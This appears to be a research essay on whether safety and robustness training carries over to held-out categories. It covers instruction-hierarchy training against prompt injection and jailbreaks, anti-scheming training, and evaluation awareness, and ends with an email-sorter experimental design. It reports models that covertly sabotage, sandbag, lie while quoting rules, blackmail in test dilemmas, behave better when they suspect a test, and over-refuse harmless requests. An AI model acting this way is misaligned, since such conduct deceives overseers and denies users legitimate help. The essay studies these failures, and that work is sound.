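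All the changes in accuracy added up to −0.355, which the researchers treat as evidence of interference. Even if the map covered only ten attacks, the average loss would be at most about 0.4 percentage points per entry. The total is also a poor summary because large gains and losses can cancel out. Not every loss is negative transfer, since training against the Pixel attack lowered robustness to Pixel itself.

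In the main experiments, most attacks were sized so that the starting classifier got between 20% and 60% of images right. This largely avoids tests that are too easy or too hard to show a difference. Training then used a growing mixture of attacks, with three added at a time. Accuracy on two of these groups improved clearly when they joined the mixture, so training on the earlier attacks had not been a full substitute for training on them.

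They also used the interactions to decide what to train on. Their method treats each attack as one arm of a slot machine and favours the attacks that seem to improve robustness overall, including against other attacks. On CIFAR-10 it reached an average robust accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 33.5% for the starting classifier and 51.4% for a method that picks attacks at random. The 0.4-point gain over random picking is about as large as the variation between runs, so tracking which attacks help or harm each other added little.

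## Safety training tested on kinds of misconduct left out of it

Held-out tests are harder to interpret in safety training, where developers train a model to avoid some kinds of misconduct and hope that it will avoid others too. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it otherwise would. A model can also seem safer just because it refuses more often, as happened in a 2024 experiment.

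### Attacks left out of instruction-hierarchy training

A company that builds a chatbot gives it instructions in a system message, such as "help customers with their accounts and never reveal this password". Users may try to override these instructions, and so may anyone who writes a web page that the chatbot reads. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source, with the system message first, then the user, then text from web pages and other tools. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions unless they conflicted with higher-ranked ones.

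The researchers left three kinds of attack out of training:

- jailbreaks;
- attempts to extract a password from the system message;
- instructions planted in the output of tools other than a web browser.

Robustness improved on all three attacks left out of training, by up to 34%, and by up to 63% on the main tests. Wallace and colleagues' comparison model was fine-tuned similarly, but only on general-capabilities data, so further training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. They take these gains as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy.

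Two of the omitted attacks were close to the training data. Training covered instructions planted in web pages, and the omitted attack that planted them in other tools differed mainly in where they appeared. The paper says that training left out attempts to extract private information, yet one of its examples of requests the model should learn to refuse is for a secret key.

Jailbreaks were less similar, but it is hard to see how the hierarchy itself would help with them, because the test put them in the system message, which the model had learned to rank highest. A general tendency to refuse would explain the gain better, and the trained model did refuse harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks more often. This tendency is a response bias, like a tool-using agent's readiness to make another call. The researchers also did not train a model on the omitted attacks, so we cannot calculate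 a retained gain.

#### What the follow-up found

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, on simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote new attacks throughout the training. Robustness carried over to many tests with different tasks, but unevenly:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system message and user | 84% | 95% |
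| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system message and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Planted instructions, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Planted instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

These results support the 2024 finding that such training also helps on tasks left out of it. However, the comparison is with GPT-5-Mini before the training, a weaker control than Wallace and colleagues used.

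The follow-up also shows how much refusal can distort the scores, since testing only attacks would have favored a less helpful model. Some training tasks penalized the model for refusing harmless requests. When the researchers removed those tasks, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7% and the safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

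People paid to keep refining their attacks still broke the safety-trained model on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original model. A model trained to attack it also became steadily more successful.

### One kind of covert action in training and many in testing

Scheming is harder to train against than outside attacks, because the model itself is the source of the deception. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. These are only a stand-in for scheming, since current models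 rarely pursue long-term secret plans.

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described the steps in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025):

1. Give the model a task along with the rules, and record its reasoning and actions.
2. Keep the records in which it behaves well and bases its reasoning on the rules.
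3. Train the model to reproduce these records without seeing the rules.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning that rewards only the actions, so that the model has less reason to disguise its thinking.

The training tasks covered one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. Some tasks could not be completed without breaking the rule, and the right response was to decline and report the conflict. Other tasks looked almost identical but had an honest solution, so a model that always refused would not earn full reward.

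The tests covered much more, including sabotage, misrepresenting facts, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). They consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The researchers treated them as out of distribution (unlike the training data) because different people had built them independently, using different methods and for different uses.

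Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both.

#### What carried over

Although the training tasks left out some kinds of misconduct, the first rule forbids all covert actions and strategic deception, which covers most of what the tests examined. The experiment therefore partly measures how well a model applies a general rule that it has practised in one setting. That ability is useful, but it is different from learning about sabotage purely from examples of something else.

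The rules also require the model to refuse when it cannot comply and to assume a violation when in doubt. More refusals would reduce covert actions in every category. The solvable tasks in training discourage unnecessary refusals, but checking whether the model still completes honest work in the new environments would require similar tasks there.

The headline figures compare each model before and after the training, so they cannot separate the effect of the covert-action tasks from the effect of extra practice in reasoning from rules. They are also averages over all the evaluations, which can hide differences between them. Such differences can be large, as the tests with eight held-out reasoning biases showed, and Hobbhahn says it is not always clear why a model keeps the behaviour in one environment but not in another.

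The researchers read the models' reasoning and counted an action as covert only if the reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the percentage reduction about the same. But the training also changed how the models reason, and a model that learned to stop stating its intentions would do better on the strict count even if it deceived just as often.

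Some of the remaining failures are hard to explain as misunderstandings. The models sometimes ignored the rules, and sometimes quoted them and lied anyway. In rare cases a model invented a rule that told it to lie.

The improvement was smaller on conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully know why, and warns against comparing this result directly with the others because it was measured differently.

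#### Two attempts to undo the training

The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. It became less likely to attempt sabotage, and more open about it when it did. It sometimes announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. The researchers still found situations where it acted covertly, so the training weakened the hidden goal without reliably removing it.

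In another test, researchers followed the anti-scheming training with training on coding tasks that used more than 100 times as much computing power. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate of nearly 9% before the anti-scheming training. The model cited the rules in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%.

### How recognising a test can improve every category

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could also explain the fall in covert actions. During training, a model could learn never to deceive, or it could learn not to deceive when a task looks like a test of honesty. Either habit earns full reward and improves the score on sabotage, sandbagging and every other held-out category, since the researchers measure all of them with tests. Adding more categories helps tell the habits apart only if the model cannot recognise some of the new tests.

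A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let a be the share of test episodes that the model recognises as tests, and let r₁ and r₀ be its rates of covert action when it does and does not recognise them. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model acts covertly in 2% of the episodes it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. If training raises the share it recognises from 40% to 95%, the measured rate falls from 12.8% to 2.9%. The model has not become more honest in either situation, and it still acts covertly 20% of the time with users who give it no reason to suspect a test.

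#### Counting and editing the model's suspicions

The researchers counted episodes in which a model's written reasoning clearly stated that it was being tested, such as by remarking that the task was a test of honesty. In the anti-scheming runs, the share of such episodes rose to about 5% for both models, roughly double the earlier figure for o3.

This increase is too small to explain the main result by itself. Even if o3 never acted covertly after making such a statement, the extra statements would lower its original 13% by less than half a percentage point. If awareness explains most of the improvement, it must be largely awareness that the model does not state.

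Counting also cannot show whether awareness *causes* better behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in chat and in simulated robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. But an obvious danger may make a task look more like a test and also make it easier to refuse. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test and was probably expected to pour a liquid, and then poured it.

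OpenAI and Apollo therefore edited the model's reasoning directly. When they removed passages in which the model mentioned being tested and had it continue from the edited reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. They chose these episodes based on the reasoning in them, so the 13% is a different figure from o3's original average.

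This is much better evidence than a comparison of aware and unaware episodes. It shows that awareness affects behaviour, and roughly by how much. The drop from 24% to 13% is a 46% reduction. If o3 had gone from never suspecting a test to always suspecting one, a reduction of that size would have lowered its average from 13% to about 7%, still well above the measured 0.4%.

That calculation assumes that awareness has the same effect before and after anti-scheming training, but the effect may be stronger afterward if the training taught the model to be careful in tests. It also assumes that deleting a sentence about a test removes the model's recognition that it is being tested, which may not be true.

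Later work gives some reason to take unstated awareness of testing seriously. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to keep its suspicions out of its reasoning but to produce a separate marker when it recognises a test. Researchers can use it to study awareness that they would miss by reading the reasoning alone. Other ways of detecting awareness may not be enough on their own. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures in open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

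OpenAI concludes that the training substantially reduced covert actions in the tests, but that the models' awareness of being tested could account for some of the reduction, so the effect might be smaller in real use. Hobbhahn thinks awareness very probably cannot explain all of the reduction and calls the result a small step in the right direction. The published figures are consistent with that view but do not show how much awareness contributed.

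#### Awareness also grew without safety training

A separate run shows that a model can become more aware of being tested without anti-scheming training. OpenAI trained an internal model with a large amount of reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, and no safety training. Between an early and a late checkpoint, explicit statements about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The reductions in covert action described above come from other runs, but this one suggests that a newer model could score better on honesty tests than an older one even if nobody had tried to make it more honest.

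### Alignment training in 2026

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training data that closely resembled their tests with training data that did not. The tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Responses that also explained the assistant's values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked about as well as the larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

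The two approaches scored about equally on the original tests but differed on a broader audit for misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained to give advice scored best overall. This looks like overfitting to the training curriculum in the first case and transfer in the second.

The conversations differed in more than their subject, though, because Claude had rewritten the advice to match its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the test dilemmas, so much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. As with OpenAI's anti-scheming rules, the constitution may also have supplied principles that cover the misconduct left out of training.

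Training on near-copies of a test could also teach a model to recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Hobbhahn found that Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested in 54% of Apollo's episodes. This is consistent with the dilemmas having taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, but does not show that they did. Hobbhahn suspects the cause was flawed reinforcement-learning tasks that rewarded cheating.

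#### Leaving out whole categories of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, held out categories more strictly. They trained copies of a version of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. Each copy was trained on 500 examples of ordinary help and 500 of good responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many categories for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

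A request can belong to two categories at once, so the researchers removed the overlap. For instance, they excluded harassment examples that also involved weapons, which made weapons a fairly clean held-out category. The narrowly trained copies still did significantly better than the original model on the excluded categories and on a general safety test.

The broadly trained copies had the same number of examples as the narrowly trained ones, so comparing them gives a useful measure of how much direct training helps. The researchers repeated the experiment with four sets of ethical principles, and the principles that ranked highest after broad training did not always rank highest after narrow training. Choosing a method by its results on categories included in training could therefore favor one that carries over less well to categories left out.

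A tendency to refuse is again a plausible explanation. The original model had no safety training, so even a crude habit of refusing would have improved its score on harmful requests. The 500 examples of ordinary help should have discouraged blanket refusal. However, a copy trained only on ordinary help would be a better reference model than the original, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would better test what the safety-trained model had learned.

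#### New tests of the same misconduct

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, held out benchmarks instead of categories. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents could work to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while one more was hidden from them. The leading method improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

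The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, then ran a separate audit that played no part in the choice. This protects the audit from selection effects. But a new deception benchmark still tests only deception, so the results do not show that training against deception reduces other misconduct, such as power-seeking.

#### Misconduct that the tests do not trigger

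A model can pass unfamiliar tests, even without recognising them as tests, if none of them contains the trigger for its misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and misconduct on the standard questions fell almost to zero. But when they added a system message about coding, which resembled the original bad training, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight questions were again misaligned.

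## An experiment that can separate transfer from its rivals

A better design can remove most of the doubts about the earlier experiments, which have simple causes such as a comparison model from another team or a test that rewards a crude habit. Some doubt will remain, because no set of tests can include every situation that might trigger misconduct. The design below again uses the example of the company that sorts customers' emails, but it would also work for tool-using agents or image classifiers.

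### Before any training

The company first divides untidy emails into categories according to what causes the trouble:

- typing errors, where the customer's fingers slip;
- unusual wording, such as rare synonyms and regional expressions;
- dictation errors, where a phone mishears the customer ("can sell my order");
- clutter, where quoted replies and adverts surround the message.

The experimenters write down the definitions of the perturbation categories before training, so that nobody can change them after seeing which tests improved. They also check how close the categories are, using a measure such as the Minimal Sample Distance, which was developed for images. If two categories are very close, the experimenters merge them or remove the overlapping examples.

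Next, it splits the emails into training and test sets before altering any of them, which avoids the kind of leak that affected the robot failure tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) takes this precaution with Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits rotated to six angles. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard as leaking test data into training, so they gave each angle its own digits.

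Finally, the company records the length of training, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the comparison that will decide the result.

### Six versions of the sorter

The table shows the six versions, or arms, when dictation is the held-out category. Every trained arm starts from the same base model and uses 5,000 emails.

| Arm | Training emails | What the arm is for | Runs for four categories |
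|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Shows whether training damaged the sorter | 0 |
| Clean | 5,000 tidy | Measures the effect of more training | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 1,000 tidy, 4,000 hard for unrelated reasons | Measures the effect of harder, more varied training | 1 |
| Left-out | 1,000 tidy, 1,000 from each of the other three categories, 1,000 irrelevant | Tests for transfer | 4 |
| Alone | 1,000 tidy, 1,000 dictated, 3,000 irrelevant | Measures direct supervision | 4 |
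| Full | 1,000 tidy, 1,000 from each of the four categories | Shows how well the sorter does with everything | 1 |

The company then rotates the held-out category so that each of the four is held out once. The clean, irrelevant and full arms stay the same, so the total is 11 training runs before any repeats.

The hard emails in the irrelevant arm are difficult for reasons other than the four kinds of damage, none of which they contain. For example, a customer might praise a product for three paragraphs before cancelling it. The company chooses these emails so that the base model gets as many wrong as it does in the four categories.

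This arm is necessary because tidy emails may be too easy to teach the sorter much. In the reinforcement learning that Huang and colleagues used, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

signal = r − r̄

If the sorter gets every answer to a tidy email right, all the signals are zero and it learns nothing from that email. Two arms can therefore train for the same number of steps and learn very different amounts. (Even a matched budget needs a definition. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues with equal optimisation budgets, training took 88 GPU-hours with PROVE and 48 with fixed caption errors.)

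The choice of irrelevant emails is probably the weakest part of the design. If they are too similar to the perturbations, the irrelevant arm will improve for the same reason as the left-out arm and hide real transfer. If they are too easy, the irrelevant arm will be a second clean arm. The distance check should therefore include the irrelevant emails.

#### What the arms measure together

Four of the arms cover every combination of two choices, whether training included dictated emails and whether it included the other three categories. Irrelevant emails fill any gap, so the amount of training on each remaining category never changes. Write I, L, H and F for the scores of the irrelevant, left-out, alone and full arms on dictated emails. Then

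effect of the other categories = L − I

effect of direct supervision = H − I

overlap = L + H − I − F

The first line estimates transfer, once the tests below have ruled out response bias. The overlap is positive when the two kinds of training together improve the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. This may happen because the model learned some of the same things from the other categories as from dictated emails, but a score close to 100% can also produce a positive overlap because it leaves little room for improvement.

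The retained gain becomes (L − I) / (F − I). Measuring it from the irrelevant arm instead of the base avoids counting a general improvement as transfer.

#### The cost

The whole design is practical for a small model. Zhou and colleagues needed 9.3 hours per run. At that rate, three repeats of the 11 runs would take about 13 days on one machine with two graphics cards, and five repeats would take about three weeks. The caption checker needs 88 GPU-hours per run, so three repeats would take about 2,900 GPU-hours.

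A developer of a much larger model may have to drop some arms. Dropping the alone arms cuts the number of runs from 11 to seven and loses only the separate measure of direct supervision. Dropping the clean arm saves just one run. The left-out and irrelevant arms have to stay because the difference between their results is the estimate of transfer.

### Tests where the habit gives the wrong answer

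Extra tests are much cheaper than extra arms. Running a model on all 3,721 items of AgentRobustBench takes about seven minutes on one of the cards that Zhou and colleagues used for training. The company can therefore afford several tests for every arm:

- It scores complaints and other emails separately. A sorter that has merely become readier to answer "complaint" will improve on the first group and get worse on the second.
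- It includes emails so garbled that nobody could sort them, for which the right response is to ask a person. A sorter that has learned always to guess will do badly on these.
- It tests each category with emails from a second source, such as real dictated emails in place of simulated ones. A sorter that has learned the quirks of the company's simulator will do worse on the real ones.
- It reports accuracy on tidy emails alongside every robustness gap.

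Training sometimes raises both correct detections and false alarms, which can make it hard to tell whether the model has improved. Xu and colleagues had this problem with their robot world model, CureWM. On LIBERO-Goal, it was much less likely to predict success for failing movements, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 38.0% of successful ones, compared with 31.0% for the model trained only on the original data.

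They therefore also measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen success received a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5. A model that lowered all its predictions by the same amount would keep the same AUROC. CureWM's was 0.743 and the comparison model's was 0.495, so CureWM's predictions had become better at separating successes from failures, as well as lower overall. The company could use the same score if its sorter gives each email a probability of being a complaint.

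Safety researchers also need some tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, because evaluation awareness could improve the results on every category at once.

### Choosing a model on the held-out category

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score can inflate that score by chance alone. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good at sorting dictated emails, but chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. If a company picks the checkpoint with the highest score and reports that score, it has used the dictated emails as validation data (data for choosing between models). The same happens when researchers look at a held-out score, revise the recipe and try again.

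Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined this problem in domain generalization, where researchers train a classifier on several sources of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a source left out of training. They found that some earlier researchers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so the choice might have depended on the test source.

Their test suite, DomainBed, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this problem, using seven image collections. Each source in a collection took a turn as the test. For each method and test source, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose among the resulting models in three ways:

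1. They took the model that did best on unused images from the training sources.
2. They left out each training source in turn, took the settings with the best average on the missing source, and retrained on all the training sources.
3. They took the model that did best on separate images from the test source. They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods and included it to show the effect.

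They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy in percent. IRM, one of the eight methods, looks for features that predict the answer in the same way in every source. Colored MNIST is a collection of digits whose colours help predict the answer, but in a different way in each source.

| How they chose the model | Ordinary training, seven collections | Best other method, seven collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
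|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out one training source | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test source | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was 0.2 points behind ordinary training when the researchers chose models using only the training sources, and 11.7 points ahead when they used the test source. A paper that chose its models this second way could have presented IRM as a large advance. Some of the 20 combinations produced much better models, but the researchers could not identify them from scores on the training sources. Using the test source could have had a larger effect, since the researchers allowed only 20 evaluations on it and used only the final checkpoint from each run.

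The second method looks the most rigorous because it imitates the final test. For ordinary training, it did 3.2 points worse than the first, but most of that gap came from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets the gap averaged only 0.8 points, so the table is weak evidence against choosing models this way.

The study also shows the value of a strong reference model. On four datasets, ordinary training beat the best previously published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They do not claim that the other methods cannot help, and their 2020 results do not cover methods developed since.

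#### A fifth category for the final test

The email company can avoid the problem by always using the last checkpoint, or by using validation emails from the categories in that arm's training to choose one. The rotation also creates a risk when the company compares recipes. If it tries several and keeps the one with the best average over all four held-out tests, it has used all four categories for selection. It then needs a fifth category that stays untested until the recipe is final.

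Researchers can also select by emphasising one run. Value optimism ranged from 30.2% to 43.0% across the four CureWM runs, and the main run had the lowest. Xu and colleagues report all four and acknowledge that they did not fix the main model's stopping point in advance. The average of the four is a better estimate of what the method achieves than the main run alone.

### How much evidence the scores contain

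#### Many trials from the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran their 1,194 runtime-error trials on only 199 tasks, with six trials per task. An agent that cannot work out the correct call for a task will probably fail all six, so the trials provide less information than 1,194 different tasks would.

Let m be the number of trials per task and ρ the correlation between results on the same task. The variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

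1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the 1,194 trials are equivalent to about 341 independent ones. The paper does not report ρ, so the table shows results for several values. The last column is the 95% margin of error for DR-Full's accuracy of 41.2% on these errors.

| Correlation within tasks | Equivalent independent trials | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | ±2.8 |
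| 0.2 | 597 | ±3.9 |
| 0.5 | 341 | ±5.2 |
| 0.8 | 239 | ±6.2 |
| 1 | 199 | ±6.8 |

The published margins seem to be calculated as if items from the same task were uncorrelated. The paper gives ±1.6 points for DR-Full's accuracy on all 3,522 perturbed items, which is the margin that 3,522 independent items would produce. If the correlation within tasks were 0.5, the margin would be about three times as wide.

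A comparison between two models suffers less from this problem, because a hard task lowers both scores. For each email, the company should average the difference between two arms over all the altered versions. It can then resample whole emails to see how much the average difference varies. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues similarly resampled whole demonstrations, keeping all the test pairs from each demonstration together.

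#### One recipe, many possible models

Resampling emails leaves out the variation between training runs, since a second run of the same recipe would produce a different model. Zhou and colleagues state that the choice of items is the only source of variation because their models always give the same answer to the same prompt, but this is true only of a finished model. The standard deviation from Huang and colleagues' three full runs covers differences between runs but, as they point out, not uncertainty about test examples.

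A claim about a training method needs both parts. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between runs, r the number of runs in each arm, τ the standard deviation of the difference between arms from one email to another, and n the number of emails. The standard error of the difference between two arms is approximately

√(2σ²/r + τ²/n)

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and τ is 20 points. With one run per arm and 400 emails, the standard error is 2.3 points. Testing on 1,600 emails instead reduces it only to 2.2, while training each arm five times and keeping the 400 emails reduces it to 1.4.

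The company should repeat every arm, because results vary more between runs for some kinds of training than for others. The four CureWM runs spanned 12.8 points, while two runs on the original data differed by one point. The CureWM runs differed slightly in length, however. Each repeat should use newly generated typos and a new random order of emails. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the search for settings, in case a method had won because of a lucky search.

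#### Four categories are only four observations

Even if the scores were exact, the company would have only four observations of whether robustness carries over to a new *category*. A sign test treats each category as one trial and counts the gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of four gains out of four would be (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so four categories cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the gains are. Five gains out of five would have a probability of 1/32, which is below the threshold.

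Even these probabilities are too favourable, because the trials are not independent. With four categories, any two arms share two of their three training categories. Suppose only training on clutter helps, and it helps with every category. Three of the four held-out tests will then show a gain, all because of clutter training. Adding categories gives more trials but increases the overlap. With ten categories, any two arms share eight of their nine training categories.

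A shared comparison model causes a similar problem. Suppose the perturbations have no effect, each arm has one run, and a lucky run scores higher on every category. All four left-out arms then beat the irrelevant arm whenever it is the unluckiest of the five. This happens with probability 1/5, more than three times the 1/16 from the sign test. Training a separate irrelevant model for each held-out category would remove this problem but would take three more runs per repeat.

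The company chose four categories that it knew how to simulate, so they are not a random sample of everything that can go wrong with an email. The company should report the gain and margin of error for each category, and treat "four out of four" only as a description of these results.

### What each pattern of results means

The table lists the main patterns for one held-out category. More than one can occur at once.

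| Result on the held-out category | Reading |
|---|---|
| The left-out arm beats the irrelevant arm on complaints and on other emails, and equals the full arm | Transfer |
| The left-out arm only equals the irrelevant arm, and the full arm beats both | Overfitting to the trained categories |
| The left-out arm beats the irrelevant arm, and the full arm is higher still | Transfer and overfitting together |
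| The clean, irrelevant and left-out arms all beat the base by about the same amount | General improvement |
| The irrelevant and left-out arms beat the clean arm by about the same amount | Benefit from harder or more varied training |
| The left-out arm gains on complaints and loses on other emails | Response bias |
| The clean and irrelevant arms fall below the base, and the left-out arm only returns to it | Repaired reference model |
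| The left-out arm does worse than the irrelevant arm | Negative transfer |

In the "repaired reference model" pattern, the perturbations only prevent damage that other training would have caused. The 27% gap closure on runtime errors mostly fits this pattern.

A sorter that improves only on dictated emails has not necessarily overfitted, because practice may have taught it a real skill that helps only with them. The test with emails from a second source helps distinguish the two, since a sorter with a real skill should also do well on those.

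### An invented set of results

Suppose the company runs the whole design five times and gets the average accuracies below, in percent. The last two columns show the left-out arm's gain over the irrelevant arm, in percentage points. Differences of less than three points between arms could easily be chance. About 80% of the dictated emails are complaints.

| Held-out category | Base | Clean | Irrelevant | Left-out | Alone | Full | Gain on complaints | Gain on other emails |
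|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 50 | 54 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 68 | +6 | +6 |
| Unusual wording | 60 | 66 | 67 | 67 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictation errors | 40 | 41 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 60 | +12 | −8 |
| Clutter | 62 | 51 | 52 | 61 | 70 | 71 | +9 | +9 |

The other arms support a much narrower conclusion than the company might have drawn from the clean and left-out arms alone. If it had trained only those two, it would have found gains in all four categories, averaging almost seven points, and might well have announced that robustness carries over to any kind of untidy email.

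On typing errors, the left-out arm scores six points higher than the irrelevant arm, and the gain is the same for complaints and other emails, which looks like transfer. The full arm is another seven points higher, so the retained gain is 6/13, or 46%. Measuring from the base model would have raised this figure to 61% by including the general benefit of training. The overlap is four points (61 + 66 − 55 − 68), which suggests that the model learned some of the same things from the other categories as from practice with typing errors.

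On unusual wording, the left-out and irrelevant arms are both seven points better than the base, and the clean arm is almost as good, so the improvement is general. Direct practice adds five points, and training on the other categories provides none of that gain.

The eight-point gain on dictation errors comes mostly from response bias. The sorter labels emails "complaint" more often, which is right for most dictated emails. If complaints and other emails counted equally, the gain would be two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

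The left-out arm beats the clean arm by ten points on clutter but does no better than the untrained model. Training on tidy emails seems to have made the sorter worse at finding the message among the clutter, and the other perturbations prevented this. The company has to train the sorter anyway, so the perturbed emails are worth including. But the company cannot claim that they made the sorter better at handling clutter than the untrained model.

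Typing errors are therefore the only category where training on the others made the sorter clearly better than both the base and the irrelevant arm. Even this gain may depend on similarity, because typing errors and dictation errors both put wrong words or letters into an otherwise normal message. The company could check by training one more arm with irrelevant emails in place of both categories. If most of the six points disappeared, they would have come from practice with dictated emails, and the company would have little reason to expect the same help with a new kind of damage.
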